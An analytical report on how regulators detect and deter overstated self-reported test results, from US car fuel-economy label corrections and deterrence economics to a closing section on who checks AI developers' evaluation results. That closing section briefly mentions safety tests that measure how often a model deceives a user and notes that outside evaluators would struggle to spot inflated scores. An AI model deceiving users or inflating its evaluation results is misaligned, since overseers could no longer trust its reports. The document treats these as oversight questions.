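| Volkswagen gasoline cars, 2019 | Payments to owners, $96.5 million | About 98,000 | $985 on average |
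| GM, 2024 | CAFE fine, about $146 million | About 5.9 million | $25 |
| GM, 2024 | 50 million retired credits | About 5.9 million | About $360 at the Hyundai and Kia credit price |

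## How the overstatements came to light

EPA's routine re-test of a pre-production car doesn't seem to have raised the first suspicion in any of the known cases.

| Case | First signal | Test that proved the error | Had a routine confirmatory test already passed the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia, 2012 | Owners' complaints to EPA, possibly a rival's tip | Coastdowns of production cars | Unknown |
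| Ford C-Max Hybrid, 2013 | Owners' complaints to EPA, road tests by the magazine Consumer Reports | EPA's laboratory test of a C-Max | Unknown for the Fusion, which supplied the C-Max's results |
| Ford, six models, 2014 | Ford's own coastdown of a Fusion Hybrid | Laboratory and track tests by Ford and EPA | Unknown, but EPA's special test of the C-Max in 2013 had missed the error |
| Mercedes C300, 2014 | EPA audit | New laboratory tests by Mercedes and EPA | Unknown |
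| Mini Cooper, 2014 | EPA road-load audit | The audit, then laboratory tests by BMW and EPA | Unknown |
| Ford Ranger and others, 2018–2021 | Employees' internal report | None: no agency announced an error | Unknown |
| Volkswagen group gasoline cars, 2019 | Investigation of the group's diesel cars | Discovery of the gear-shifting software | Unknown |
| GM, 2024 | In-use tests | In-use tests by GM and EPA | Unknown |

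The last column is so empty because EPA doesn't announce which cars it has re-tested, but we can make a reasonable guess for the two largest cases. If EPA picks 15% of test groups independently, the chance that it skipped all 43 of GM's affected groups is 0.85^43, or about 0.1%. For Hyundai and Kia's 13 groups, it is 12%. EPA therefore very probably tested some of these cars before they went on sale, and the overstatements still didn't come to light.

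### The campaign over the Elantra

Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, asked EPA to re-test the Hyundai Elantra almost a year before Hyundai lowered its ratings. The group's letter, Consumer Watchdog's *EPA MPG for 2011, 2012 Hyundai Elantra, request for re-test* (2011), listed results well below the label's 29 mpg city, 40 highway and 33 combined:

- A USA Today writer averaged 22 mpg in his own car.
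- Motor Trend's testers averaged 25.9 mpg.
- Consumers Union, which publishes Consumer Reports, got 39 mpg on the highway but only 20 in the city.
- Eighteen owners who reported their mileage to the government averaged about 29 mpg.

Other people had no such trouble. One reviewer, in an article that Consumer Watchdog republished, got 34.2 mpg, and the magazine Automobile reported an indicated 36. Hyundai pointed to a J.D. Power survey in which Elantra owners were the happiest in the compact class, according to Autoblog's *Consumer group cries foul on Hyundai's 40 mpg claim* (2011). The car site Cars.com included the Elantra in two group tests in 2011. It came second in one and last in the other, according to *Mileage Tests of Hyundai and Kia Vehicles In Line With EPA Results* (Thomas, 2012).

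These results range from 22 to 36 mpg, so no single one could have revealed an error as small as the one EPA eventually corrected, when it lowered the combined rating from 33 to 32 mpg.

Consumer Watchdog made a better argument in its later letter to Hyundai, which had defended the Elantra's 40 mpg highway label by citing Consumer Reports' result of 39 mpg. The group compared Consumer Reports' highway results for ten compact cars with their labels. Eight cars beat their labels, by an average of 3.3 mpg, one matched its label, and only the Elantra fell short. Comparing cars in the same test cancels out whatever makes that test easier than EPA's. Measured against its label, the Elantra did about 4 mpg worse than its rivals did against theirs. EPA later cut the Elantra's highway rating by 2 mpg.

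Consumer Watchdog was right that the label was too high, but it focused more on city mileage and wondered whether Hyundai had tested the car in a fuel-saving "ECO" mode. EPA cut the city rating by only 1 mpg, so most of the error was elsewhere on the label, and EPA traced it to the coastdown tests.

It's hard to know how much the campaign mattered. *Can Consumers Trust The EPA Mileage Stickers On Cars?*, a newspaper article that Consumer Watchdog republished, reports that the group eventually appealed to the White House. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that owners' complaints prompted EPA to test the Elantra. EPA's announcement also mentions complaints but doesn't name the group.

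### What rivals knew

Carmakers routinely test each other's cars and have the tracks and laboratories to do it properly, but their public comparisons were less rigorous. In September 2011 Ford had dozens of reporters drive a Focus and an Elantra around a 2.5-mile course at 45 mph. According to The Truth About Cars' *Fuel Economy Fudge-Gate* (2011), the Focus averaged 40.4 mpg and the Elantra 37.8, although the Elantra had the higher highway rating. The exercise was closer to advertising than to evidence, because Ford picked the speed and the course, and no EPA cycle consists of driving at a steady 45 mph.

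US engineers told an Autoblog writer off the record that they couldn't reproduce Hyundai's and Kia's advertised figures in their own tests. The article includes none of their results.

A rival may also have tipped off EPA. Margo Oge, who had run EPA's transportation office, told the trade paper Automotive News that a "credible" senior vice president of a US carmaker phoned her in 2010 and accused the Korean brands of cheating. She said she then launched the audit (Kreindler, 2012, *Detroit Three Dimed Out Hyundai/Kia Over MPG*). GM and Chrysler denied making the call, and Ford said it couldn't comment on "any specific discussions" (Maley, 2012).

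The claim is unproven. It depends solely on Oge's memory of a phone call, and she named neither the caller nor the company. The date also fits slightly poorly, because few of the cars that later got lower ratings were on sale in 2010. But Maley (2013), in *EPA To Reveal Their Results Of MPG Audits*, also dates EPA's interest in coastdown tests to 2010. A call that year could have led EPA to resume the checks, and complaints in 2011 could have led it to check the Elantra.

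John German, a former EPA employee, told the newspaper that the agency used to pay an independent laboratory to repeat coastdowns on up to 10 vehicles a year, but stopped roughly 20 years before the Hyundai case because it had never found an error. For most of the years in between, an error like Hyundai's was unlikely to surface except through complaints, rivals or the company's own staff. EPA later revived the checks and had audited about twenty vehicles by October 2013.

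### Consumer Reports and the 47-mpg Fords

Consumer Reports runs the most consistent of the outside tests. Its testers break each car in for 2,000 miles, fit a precise meter to the fuel line, and drive a stop-and-go course on the magazine's track. They then drive a five-mile stretch of Connecticut highway in both directions at 65 mph.

In December 2012 *Consumer Reports* published fuel economy results for Ford's two new hybrids and sent the results to EPA. The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Says Ford Overstating Some New Model MPG* (2012) lists the two cars with 16 other models, mostly hybrids. Five of the 18 are below.

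| Model | Label, combined mpg | Consumer Reports, overall mpg | Extra gallons per 100 miles | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford C-Max Hybrid | 47 | 37 | 0.58 | To 43, then 40 |
| Ford Fusion Hybrid | 47 | 39 | 0.44 | To 42 |
| Toyota Prius C | 50 | 43 | 0.33 | None |
| Toyota Prius | 50 | 44 | 0.27 | None |
| Infiniti M35h | 29 | 25 | 0.55 | None |

The Fusion result deserved more attention than it got, because that car's label stayed at 47 mpg for another year and a half.

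But the same table includes cars whose labels EPA has never corrected. The Prius C fell 7 mpg short of its label, a gap only 1 mpg smaller than the Fusion's. In fuel used per mile, the Infiniti was almost as far off as the C-Max. Treating these gaps as proof of overstatement would have meant accusing Toyota and Infiniti too.

Saccucci, Romm and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Consumer Reports' Passenger Vehicle Average MPG Estimates*, later measured how large such gaps usually are by comparing the magazine's results with the window stickers for 397 models from 2009 to 2016. For hybrids, the label was 3.3 mpg higher on average. Adding 3.3 to the magazine's results for the Fords gives 40.3 for the C-Max and 42.3 for the Fusion, within 0.3 mpg of their final ratings of 40 and 42. Some of this agreement is luck, since the same adjustment gives 47.3 for the Prius, nearly 3 mpg below its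 label.

After the C-Max correction, Consumer Reports (2013) searched its data for other pairs of cars that shared a rating but had different results. It found six, including the Chevrolet Equinox and Traverse. Both were labelled 19 mpg but got 18 and 16 mpg, a difference of 0.69 gallons per 100 miles, which is five times the difference between the C-Max and the Fusion. The magazine didn't think this proved anything underhanded, and EPA hasn't corrected either label.

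In February 2013, Hyundai circulated a chart that appeared to show its revised ratings matching Consumer Reports' results better than most brands' did. The magazine replied that it hadn't done the analysis and couldn't confirm it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Reports rejects claim that it did Hyundai mileage study* (2013).

### Bias and noise in real-world mileage

US labels are about right on average. ICCT (2017) found them the most realistic of the official figures it compared across several countries. Greene, Khattak and colleagues analysed 75,000 mileage estimates that drivers had submitted to the government website fueleconomy.gov (*What is the evidence concerning the gap between on-road and Environmental Protection*, 2017). They found only a small average bias but wide variation between drivers. The professional road tests that Nealon describes also varied, with individual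 vehicles ranging from about 20% below their EPA ratings to 20% above.

Averaging reduces this kind of noise. If 95% of owners get within 7 mpg of a correct rating, the average of n owners has a margin of error of about 7/√n mpg.

- Fourteen C-Max owners had reported by December 2012, when Consumer Reports' *Owners report Ford's latest hybrids don't live up to 47-mpg claims* (2012) appeared. Their average was 40.5 mpg, with a margin of 1.9, so the 47 mpg label was very unlikely to be right. The final rating was 40.
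- Five Fusion Hybrid owners averaged 37.1, with a margin of 3.1. They were also right that 47 was too high, but their average was 5 mpg below the final rating.
- The 18 Elantra owners averaged about 29, with a margin of 1.6. The correct rating was 32, so they made the error look about four times as large as it was.

Detecting an error of 1 mpg would take reports from about 50 owners, if those owners are typical. People who feel cheated may be more likely to report their mileage, and collecting more reports in the same way won't correct that bias. Greene and colleagues therefore called for a properly designed survey.

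A change in the label formula in 2008 made drivers' complaints more informative. Drivers had complained since labelling began in the 1970s, but a complaint gave EPA little reason to suspect a particular manufacturer when nearly every car missed its rating. In Consumer Reports' tests, 90% of cars from model years 2000 to 2006 fell short of their labels. For model years 2009 to 2016, the share was 57%, and the average gap had shrunk from 2.0 to 0.8 mpg.

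Hybrids attract complaints even when their labels are correct. One reason is the mpg unit, which makes the same percentage shortfall look bigger on an efficient car, as Hyundai argued in defence of the Elantra. Another is driving speed. The newspaper article on EPA's stickers suggested that Ford's hybrids could use their batteries up to 62 mph, just below the 65 mph of Consumer Reports' highway test.

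Diesels have the opposite problem. In Saccucci and colleagues' data, diesels had an average label of 30.5 mpg, but owners reported 36.1. If a manufacturer had overstated such a car's rating by 10%, its label would have read about 33.6, and owners would still have got better mileage than the label promised. Complaints would therefore direct EPA towards hybrids and away from diesels, regardless of which labels manufacturers had overstated more.

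### Which check could find which error

A laboratory re-test was enough to expose the C-Max's first error, as long as EPA tested a C-Max instead of repeating the Fusion's tests. It may also have been enough to expose the Mercedes's error, which EPA hasn't explained.

Detecting the false road loads for the Hyundai, Kia and Mini cars required a coastdown of a production car. A coastdown could also have revealed Ford's 2014 error. Although only people at Ford could see the faulty wind-tunnel conversion, anyone with a Fusion Hybrid and a test track could have measured its effect.

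Neither a standard laboratory re-test nor a coastdown would have caught Volkswagen's shifting software. If the Ford employees' concerns in 2018 were justified, Ford's error may have been too small for outsiders to detect. In-use tests revealed GM's excess, but no cause has been published, so we can't tell whether a different kind of check would have found it earlier.

A road test can in principle detect any of these errors, because the car faces real air drag and runs its everyday software, but it isn't precise enough to catch most of them. Only 48% of the models in Saccucci and colleagues' study came within 1 mpg of their labels. The corrections to the combined city-highway ratings of the Mini and the Volkswagen group's cars never exceeded 1 mpg, so a magazine had no realistic chance of noticing those errors.

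### The cases nobody found

Routine confirmatory testing looks less effective in this record than it is, because an inflated result that EPA corrects before a car goes on sale never leads to a restatement and so is not listed.

The known cases also leave out overstatements that nobody has detected, so their number depends heavily on how hard anyone looked and doesn't measure how often manufacturers get their ratings wrong. EPA required only two corrections between 2000 and the Hyundai and Kia announcement, a period when it mostly didn't check road load. There were then five sets of corrections, counting Hyundai and Kia's, between November 2012 and the end of 2014. The new audits are the simpler explanation for this increase, though manufacturers may also have become more careless or more tempted to overstate as fuel economy rules tightened.

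Dividing the known cases by the number of cars EPA audited wouldn't give an error rate either, because EPA chose some of those cars in response to complaints. To calculate an error rate, we would need the results for cars EPA picked at random, including the ones that passed.

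## What a sampling rate detects and deters

The sampling rate, s, is the probability that EPA re-tests a particular result. The detection power, q, is the probability that a re-test exposes the error when a result is wrong. EPA therefore catches a single false result with probability s × q. Its sampling rate is usually 15%, so this probability is 15% if re-tests never miss an error and 7.5% if they miss half of them.

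### One false result or twelve

A company with several false results escapes only if EPA misses all of them. It gets away with one with probability 1 − sq. If EPA picks results independently, the company gets away with all n of them with probability (1 − sq)^n. The chance that EPA catches at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − sq)^n

Here are three cases with a sampling rate of 15%:

- One car model has a false result, and the re-test always exposes it. The chance of detection is 15%.
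- Twelve models have false results, and the re-test always exposes them. The chance is 1 − 0.85^12, or about 86%.
- Twelve models have false results because of a wrong road load, and EPA's re-test uses the same road load. Detection power is zero, so the chance is 1 − 1^12, which is also zero.

EPA is more likely to catch a mistake that affects many models than a mistake in one, as long as the re-test can expose it, because each affected model gives EPA another chance to find it. Once EPA has found one false result, it can look for the same mistake elsewhere, as it did after auditing the Hyundai Elantra.

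The table shows the chance of catching at least one of twelve false results at different sampling rates.

| Detection power | 15% sampled | 30% sampled | 100% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 61% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 17% | 31% | 72% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the product of the sampling rate s and the detection power q matters, so doubling either has the same effect. A few good tests can therefore catch more than many bad ones. Suppose EPA audits the road loads of ten cars a year, picked at random from 600 test groups, and a company has understated the road loads of twelve groups. The sampling rate is 1.7%, but EPA has an 18% chance of catching the company that year. If the company repeats the error on twelve new groups every year, the chance reaches 64% after five years. Laboratory re-tests that use the company's own road loads would never catch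 the error.

The formula behind the 50% row assumes that each re-test has an independent chance of exposing the error, but re-tests of a shared error will often all succeed or all fail. If there is a 50% chance that EPA's method can detect this kind of error, the chance of catching at least one of the twelve at a 15% sampling rate is half of 86%, or 43%, and no amount of sampling can raise it above 50%.

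The chance of detecting an error also depends on its size. Suppose the result of a road-load audit varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2%, and EPA acts if it finds a road load more than 5% above the reported figure. The audit will almost always expose an error of 14%, the smallest that EPA reported for Hyundai and Kia. It will expose an error of 5% half the time and an error of 3% only 16% of the time.

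EPA could catch half of the 3% errors by lowering its tolerance to 3%, but then about 7% of cars with honestly reported fuel economy would fail the audit, up from 0.6%.

### When overstating pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment*, which starts from the premise that people don't automatically obey the law. A company that cares only about money will be deterred if:

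chance of detection × sanction > gain

If a false rating is worth $10 million to a company and EPA has a 15% chance of catching it, the sanction has to exceed $67 million to deter the company. Halving the chance of detection and doubling the sanction leaves the company's expected loss unchanged. Since tests cost money and fines raise it, the best policy on this reasoning would seem to be very few tests and very large fines.

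There are good reasons not to go that far. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the field, includes mistakes and marginal deterrence among the complications it covers. An audit can wrongly fail a car whose fuel economy was reported honestly, which is much worse if the fine would ruin the company. And if the fine is ruinous for any overstatement, a company that has already added 1 mpg to its figure has little reason not to add 4.

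Companies also expect the sanctions that EPA and the courts actually impose, not the legal maximum. In the Hyundai and Kia case, the maximum fine was $37,500 a car. On the estimates below, a detection chance of less than 1% would have been enough to deter the companies if they had expected that fine, but they settled for a fine of about $85 a car.

### What Hyundai and Kia stood to gain

The drop in the affected cars' prices after the correction gives a rough idea of the gain. Gillingham and colleagues estimated that prices fell by an average of $294, or 1.2%. The standard error was $91, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $120 to $470. When they allowed the effect to vary with the size of the correction, the estimated drop for an average correction was only $132.

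To use $132 to $294 as the companies' gain per car, we have to assume that:

- the false ratings had raised prices by as much as the correction lowered them;
- Hyundai and Kia, and not their dealers, received the extra money;
- the false ratings didn't increase the number of cars sold.

The third assumption is doubtful, because Hyundai built an advertising campaign around 40 mpg. Gillingham and colleagues found no clear fall in sales after the correction, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. If the campaign attracted buyers, the gain was larger than estimated here.

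The companies also gained greenhouse gas credits worth about $169 a car, which they later forfeited. The table compares gains and losses per car, using the sanctions from the settlements. For the payments to owners, it uses the maximum, $439.

| Included | Loss if caught | Gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $85 | $132–294 | Even 100% isn't enough |
| Fine and credits | $254 | $301–463 | Even 100% isn't enough |
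| Fine, corrective measures, payments to owners and states | $612 | $132–294 | 22–48% |
| All of these and credits | $781 | $301–463 | 39–59% |

These totals are approximate, because the fine and the payments to owners covered different numbers of cars.

Including the credits makes deterrence harder, although it increases the total loss. A company that overstates its ratings is certain to receive the credits but gives them back only if someone catches it, so forfeiture at face value cancels the gain only if detection is certain. A company that can neither use nor sell extra credits loses nothing by forfeiting them, so only the rest of the sanction can deter it.

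The payments to owners and states provided most of the deterrent in this case. Without them, the companies could have expected to profit even if they had known that EPA would find the error.

This comparison of loss and gain leaves out the credits. If a company overstates the results of one test group, EPA samples 15% of groups, and its re-test always catches the overstatement, the expected loss is 15% of $612, or $92 a car. That is less than even the lower estimate of the gain. The loss would have to be between $880 and $1,960 a car to deter the company.

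With false results in 13 test groups, the number in the government's complaint, the chance of detection rises to 88% and the expected loss to about $540, which would have been enough to deter false reporting. But Hyundai and Kia's error was in their road loads, so ordinary confirmatory tests had almost no chance of detecting it and almost no deterrent effect. Any deterrence had to come from road-load audits, complaints and the risk that an employee would talk.

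### Random and targeted re-tests

The discussion so far has assumed that EPA picks cars at random and that companies ignore what it does. In practice each side reacts to the other, which economists model as an inspection game. Suppose a company gains $10 million from a false rating and pays $80 million if EPA catches it. A re-test costs EPA $50,000 and always detects a false rating. An undetected false rating costs drivers $5 million, which EPA counts as its own loss.

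| | EPA re-tests | EPA doesn't re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports honestly | Company: $0; EPA: −$50,000 | Company: $0; EPA: $0 |
| Company overstates | Company: −$70 million; EPA: −$50,000 | Company: +$10 million; EPA: −$5 million |

The stable outcome is for both EPA and the company to act unpredictably. If EPA always re-tests, the company will be honest, and EPA will be tempted to skip the test and save the $50,000. If EPA never re-tests, the company will overstate. In the stable outcome, EPA re-tests 12.5% of the time, which makes the company's expected loss from overstating equal to its gain. The company overstates 1% of the time, which makes the re-test just worth its cost to EPA.

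In this game, a higher fine doesn't reduce cheating. If the fine doubles from $80 million to $160 million, EPA can deter the company with half as many tests, so it cuts its testing rate to 6.25%, and the company still overstates 1% of the time. EPA does better if it commits to a rate in advance. With the $80 million fine and a 15% rate, overstating costs the company $12 million on average, more than the $10 million it gains. At the 2020 rate of at most 7% of test groups, overstating would be profitable in this example. This supports a fixed testing target that EPA can't quietly cut in a difficult year.

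With purely targeted testing, EPA might re-test only the 15 most suspicious of 100 cars. If companies could guess which ones those were, they could safely overstate fuel economy on the other 85. Volkswagen's diesels were safe in roughly this sense, because EPA gave diesels no extra scrutiny. Picking the 15 at random would deter overstatement on all 100, because any car could be tested.

But random testing can give some cars a higher chance of selection than others. Suppose ten of the cars are hybrids, and a false rating on a hybrid is worth $20 million because buyers care more about its mileage. EPA then needs to give each hybrid at least a 25% chance of being tested, but other cars only 12.5%. That takes an average of 2.5 tests for the hybrids and 11.25 for the rest, or just under 14 in total. EPA can raise the odds for cars it suspects, and because the final choice is still random, companies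 can't be sure that any car will escape testing.

### Lighter penalties for self-reporting

A company that finds its own error has to decide whether to tell EPA. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a lighter penalty for violators who report themselves can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence.

In the example above, a company that stays silent about a false rating has a 15% chance of paying $80 million, or $12 million on average. Suppose EPA sets a fixed fine of $11 million for companies that report their own false ratings. A company with a false rating should then report it, because $11 million is less than $12 million. Deliberately overstating a rating would still lose money, because the company gains only $10 million from it.

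Kaplow and Shavell identified two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect the companies that come forward, and those companies face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one, which benefits those that are risk-averse. Friehe (2006) notes in *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* that lighter treatment of people who report themselves is common in practice.

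The penalty discount for confessing has to be larger when detection is less likely. If EPA had almost no chance of finding a road-load error, a company would stay silent rather than confess and pay even a small fine. The full discount available under EPA's Audit Policy therefore makes sense for errors that only the company is likely to find. As long as EPA also recovers any gain from the overstatement, a company can't profit by overstating on purpose and confessing later.

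Ford's 2014 disclosure roughly fits this theory. The company paid no federal fine but compensated owners, so reporting the error still cost it money. Employees who know about a problem, as in Ford's 2018 case, raise the chance of detection, which makes self-reporting more attractive.

### A field trial in Gujarat

Most of this reasoning depends on companies responding to incentives as the theory predicts. The best experimental evidence on this comes from pollution regulation. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

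Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably reported readings they never took.

For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
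- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the two sets of readings agreed.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured emissions at a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates in smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

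The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors.

Average pollution at these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. This result is less secure than the one on honest reporting, because the drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

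The trial can't show that EPA's 15% rate is high enough, even though the trial's own rate was close to it at 20%. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they couldn't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomised its timing.

Detection power was also high in Gujarat because the colleges took their own samples at the same places in the plant and didn't reuse the auditors' readings. The closest US equivalent is a road-load audit, which EPA carries out on far fewer cars. An ordinary confirmatory test is more like checking an auditor's arithmetic while accepting the readings.

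US carmakers test their own cars, so they have at least as strong a conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the plant, but EPA can punish them directly. The repeat visits in Gujarat affected the auditors' pay but didn't give the regulator enough detail to penalise individual plants. The trial is therefore good evidence that unannounced repeat measurements can make people report more honestly when the results have consequences for them, but weak evidence about what sampling rate EPA needs.

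### The widening gap in Europe

European data show how much manufacturers can overstate fuel economy when they have a stronger reason to do so. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel consumption with fuel card records from about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. The records cover 24 million fill-ups between 2004 and 2015 and include the odometer reading at each one.

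Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's tested fuel consumption. Cars used about 10% to 15% more fuel on the road than in the test, and some of that gap may have come from unrealistic test conditions. The European Union then announced a CO2 standard, and several countries began to tax cars by their official emissions. For cars released in 2014, the gap was more than 45%.

Official fuel consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, while consumption on the road was still 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in test results since the policy began was false.

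The gap grew at all ten brands that Reynaert and Sallee compared. It still grew when they controlled for the car model, annual mileage and the time of driving, so a change in the mix of cars or in traffic doesn't explain it. They had no unregulated European carmakers to compare with, so they couldn't prove that the policy caused the increase. But the timing fits well, and they couldn't think of a plausible alternative.

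European manufacturers paid the laboratories that tested their cars, much as the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors. The rules also left testers a lot of freedom. According to press and industry accounts that Reynaert and Sallee cite, testers taped over gaps in the bodywork, removed wing mirrors and overinflated the tyres before coastdown tests.

US law is much more explicit about the test car and procedure, and US labels have stayed roughly accurate on average. EPA's re-tests may be part of the reason, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because the US label includes a correction for real-world driving and the two regions have different test cycles and taxes.

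The European record shows a weakness in looking for false ratings by comparing cars with their rivals. Consumer Watchdog noticed the Elantra because it did worse against its label than rival cars did against theirs. If every manufacturer overstates fuel economy by a similar amount, no car stands out, and only a comparison with actual fuel use or an independent measurement of road load would reveal the problem.

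Reynaert and Sallee also simulated a manufacturer making its cars look 5% more efficient while all its competitors stayed honest. Its profits rose by 20% without a CO2 standard and by 38% with one. If all the others overstated their efficiency, the one honest company lost 10% of its profits without a standard and 16% with one. The simulation leaves out legal risk and the cost of manipulating the test, and it assumes that the ratings completely fool buyers. Even so, the results suggest that the earlier estimate of Hyundai and Kia's gain, which doesn't include extra sales, may be much too low.

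Payments to buyers may also fail to deter false ratings when a manufacturer's main motive is to avoid a standard. In most of the simulations with a standard, false ratings left buyers better off but harmed everyone else through extra pollution. Buyers gained because manufacturers saved on compliance and passed part of the saving on in lower prices.

### Reputation and the withheld certificate

The calculations above count only money that changed hands, but a carmaker may fear other things more, such as losing a certificate of conformity. Hyundai and Kia's test groups averaged about 90,000 cars, which sold for around $21,000 each. One month without a certificate for such a group would cost about $160 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, especially if the company could sell the cars later, but losing certificates for several groups at once could easily cost more than the $100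 million fine.

In the Volkswagen diesel case, regulators forced the company to take its cars off the market quickly. Reynaert and Sallee point out that the threat of removal has a limit, because regulators could hardly do the same if most new cars were affected. They suspect that European manufacturers felt safer because their competitors were overstating fuel economy too.

The threat of losing a certificate is also less convincing for a fuel economy error than for illegal pollution. Hyundai, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and BMW corrected their labels and kept selling the cars. A company that expects the same treatment has little reason to fear losing its certificate over an error of 1 or 2 mpg.

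The cost of a damaged reputation is harder to estimate. Gillingham and colleagues compared the affected Hyundai and Kia models with other cars from the same brands, so their $294 estimate excludes any damage to the whole brand and can't be used to judge whether people stopped trusting Hyundai. They found no increase in advertising after the correction, so the companies don't appear to have spent more to win buyers back.

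The carmakers' objection is probably right for a company that advertises its mileage as heavily as Hyundai did, and bad publicity may deter more than the fine. But that only makes the sanction in Becker's condition larger. The company still has to believe that someone will find the error, and the public has to hear about it. EPA makes no announcement when it lowers a figure in a routine confirmatory test before the car goes on sale, so the company's reputation doesn't suffer.

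## Who checks AI developers' evaluation results

AI companies also test their own models and publish the results. Outsiders test some of these models, but no agency routinely repeats a share of the companies' tests the way EPA does for cars. Most outside testing in late 2026 depends on agreements that a company can refuse.

### What developers report

A developer-reported evaluation result is a finding about an AI model's capability or safety, produced and published by the company that built the model. It might be the share of a set of maths problems the model solves (capability) or how often the model deceives a user in a staged situation (safety).

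Most of these results appear in system cards, the long documents that companies publish with new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and covered a model that Anthropic hadn't released.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing power that testers use to draw out its best performance. Two honest testers can therefore get quite different scores from the same model.

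The results matter because companies have written capability thresholds into their safety frameworks. The companies have promised stronger safeguards or a fuller account of the risk if a model crosses one. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed them.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities progressing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI also has to be a plausible cause of the increase, rather than another factor such as extra computing power.

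### What the law requires

Three laws require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report on the models' risks, but none requires anyone to repeat the developers' tests.

| Law | Can officials test the model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The act gives them no such power | $1 million per violation |
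| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The act gives them no such power | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The EU act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission can run its own evaluation if the company's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. A company that refuses access risks the fine in the table, and the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

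A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the act. It goes further on outside testing, since companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

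California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030.

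SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can sue over them. The act also protects employees who come forward, but without such an employee or a re-test, it's hard to see how the attorney general would learn that a figure was false.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and imposes similar reporting duties. Like California's law, it doesn't require a second test.

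For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million in Europe and $1 million for a single violation in California.

US companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A pledge of this kind leaves each company to choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms.

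### Outside tests are mostly different tests

Two government bodies test models before release: the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science and technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Both rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

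Private groups do much of the remaining checking. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes as outside testers. It had given assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

These testers rarely repeat what the company did. OpenAI describes the work as open-ended testing in which outside teams "apply their own methods", and says the results supplement its own evaluations. New methods can reveal risks the company never looked for. But when the tests differ, a gap between their results doesn't show that the company's figure was wrong.

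METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, often depends on the developer's own figures. Its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of tests to complement that information. It would have had little chance of noticing if some of the 212 scores had been too high.

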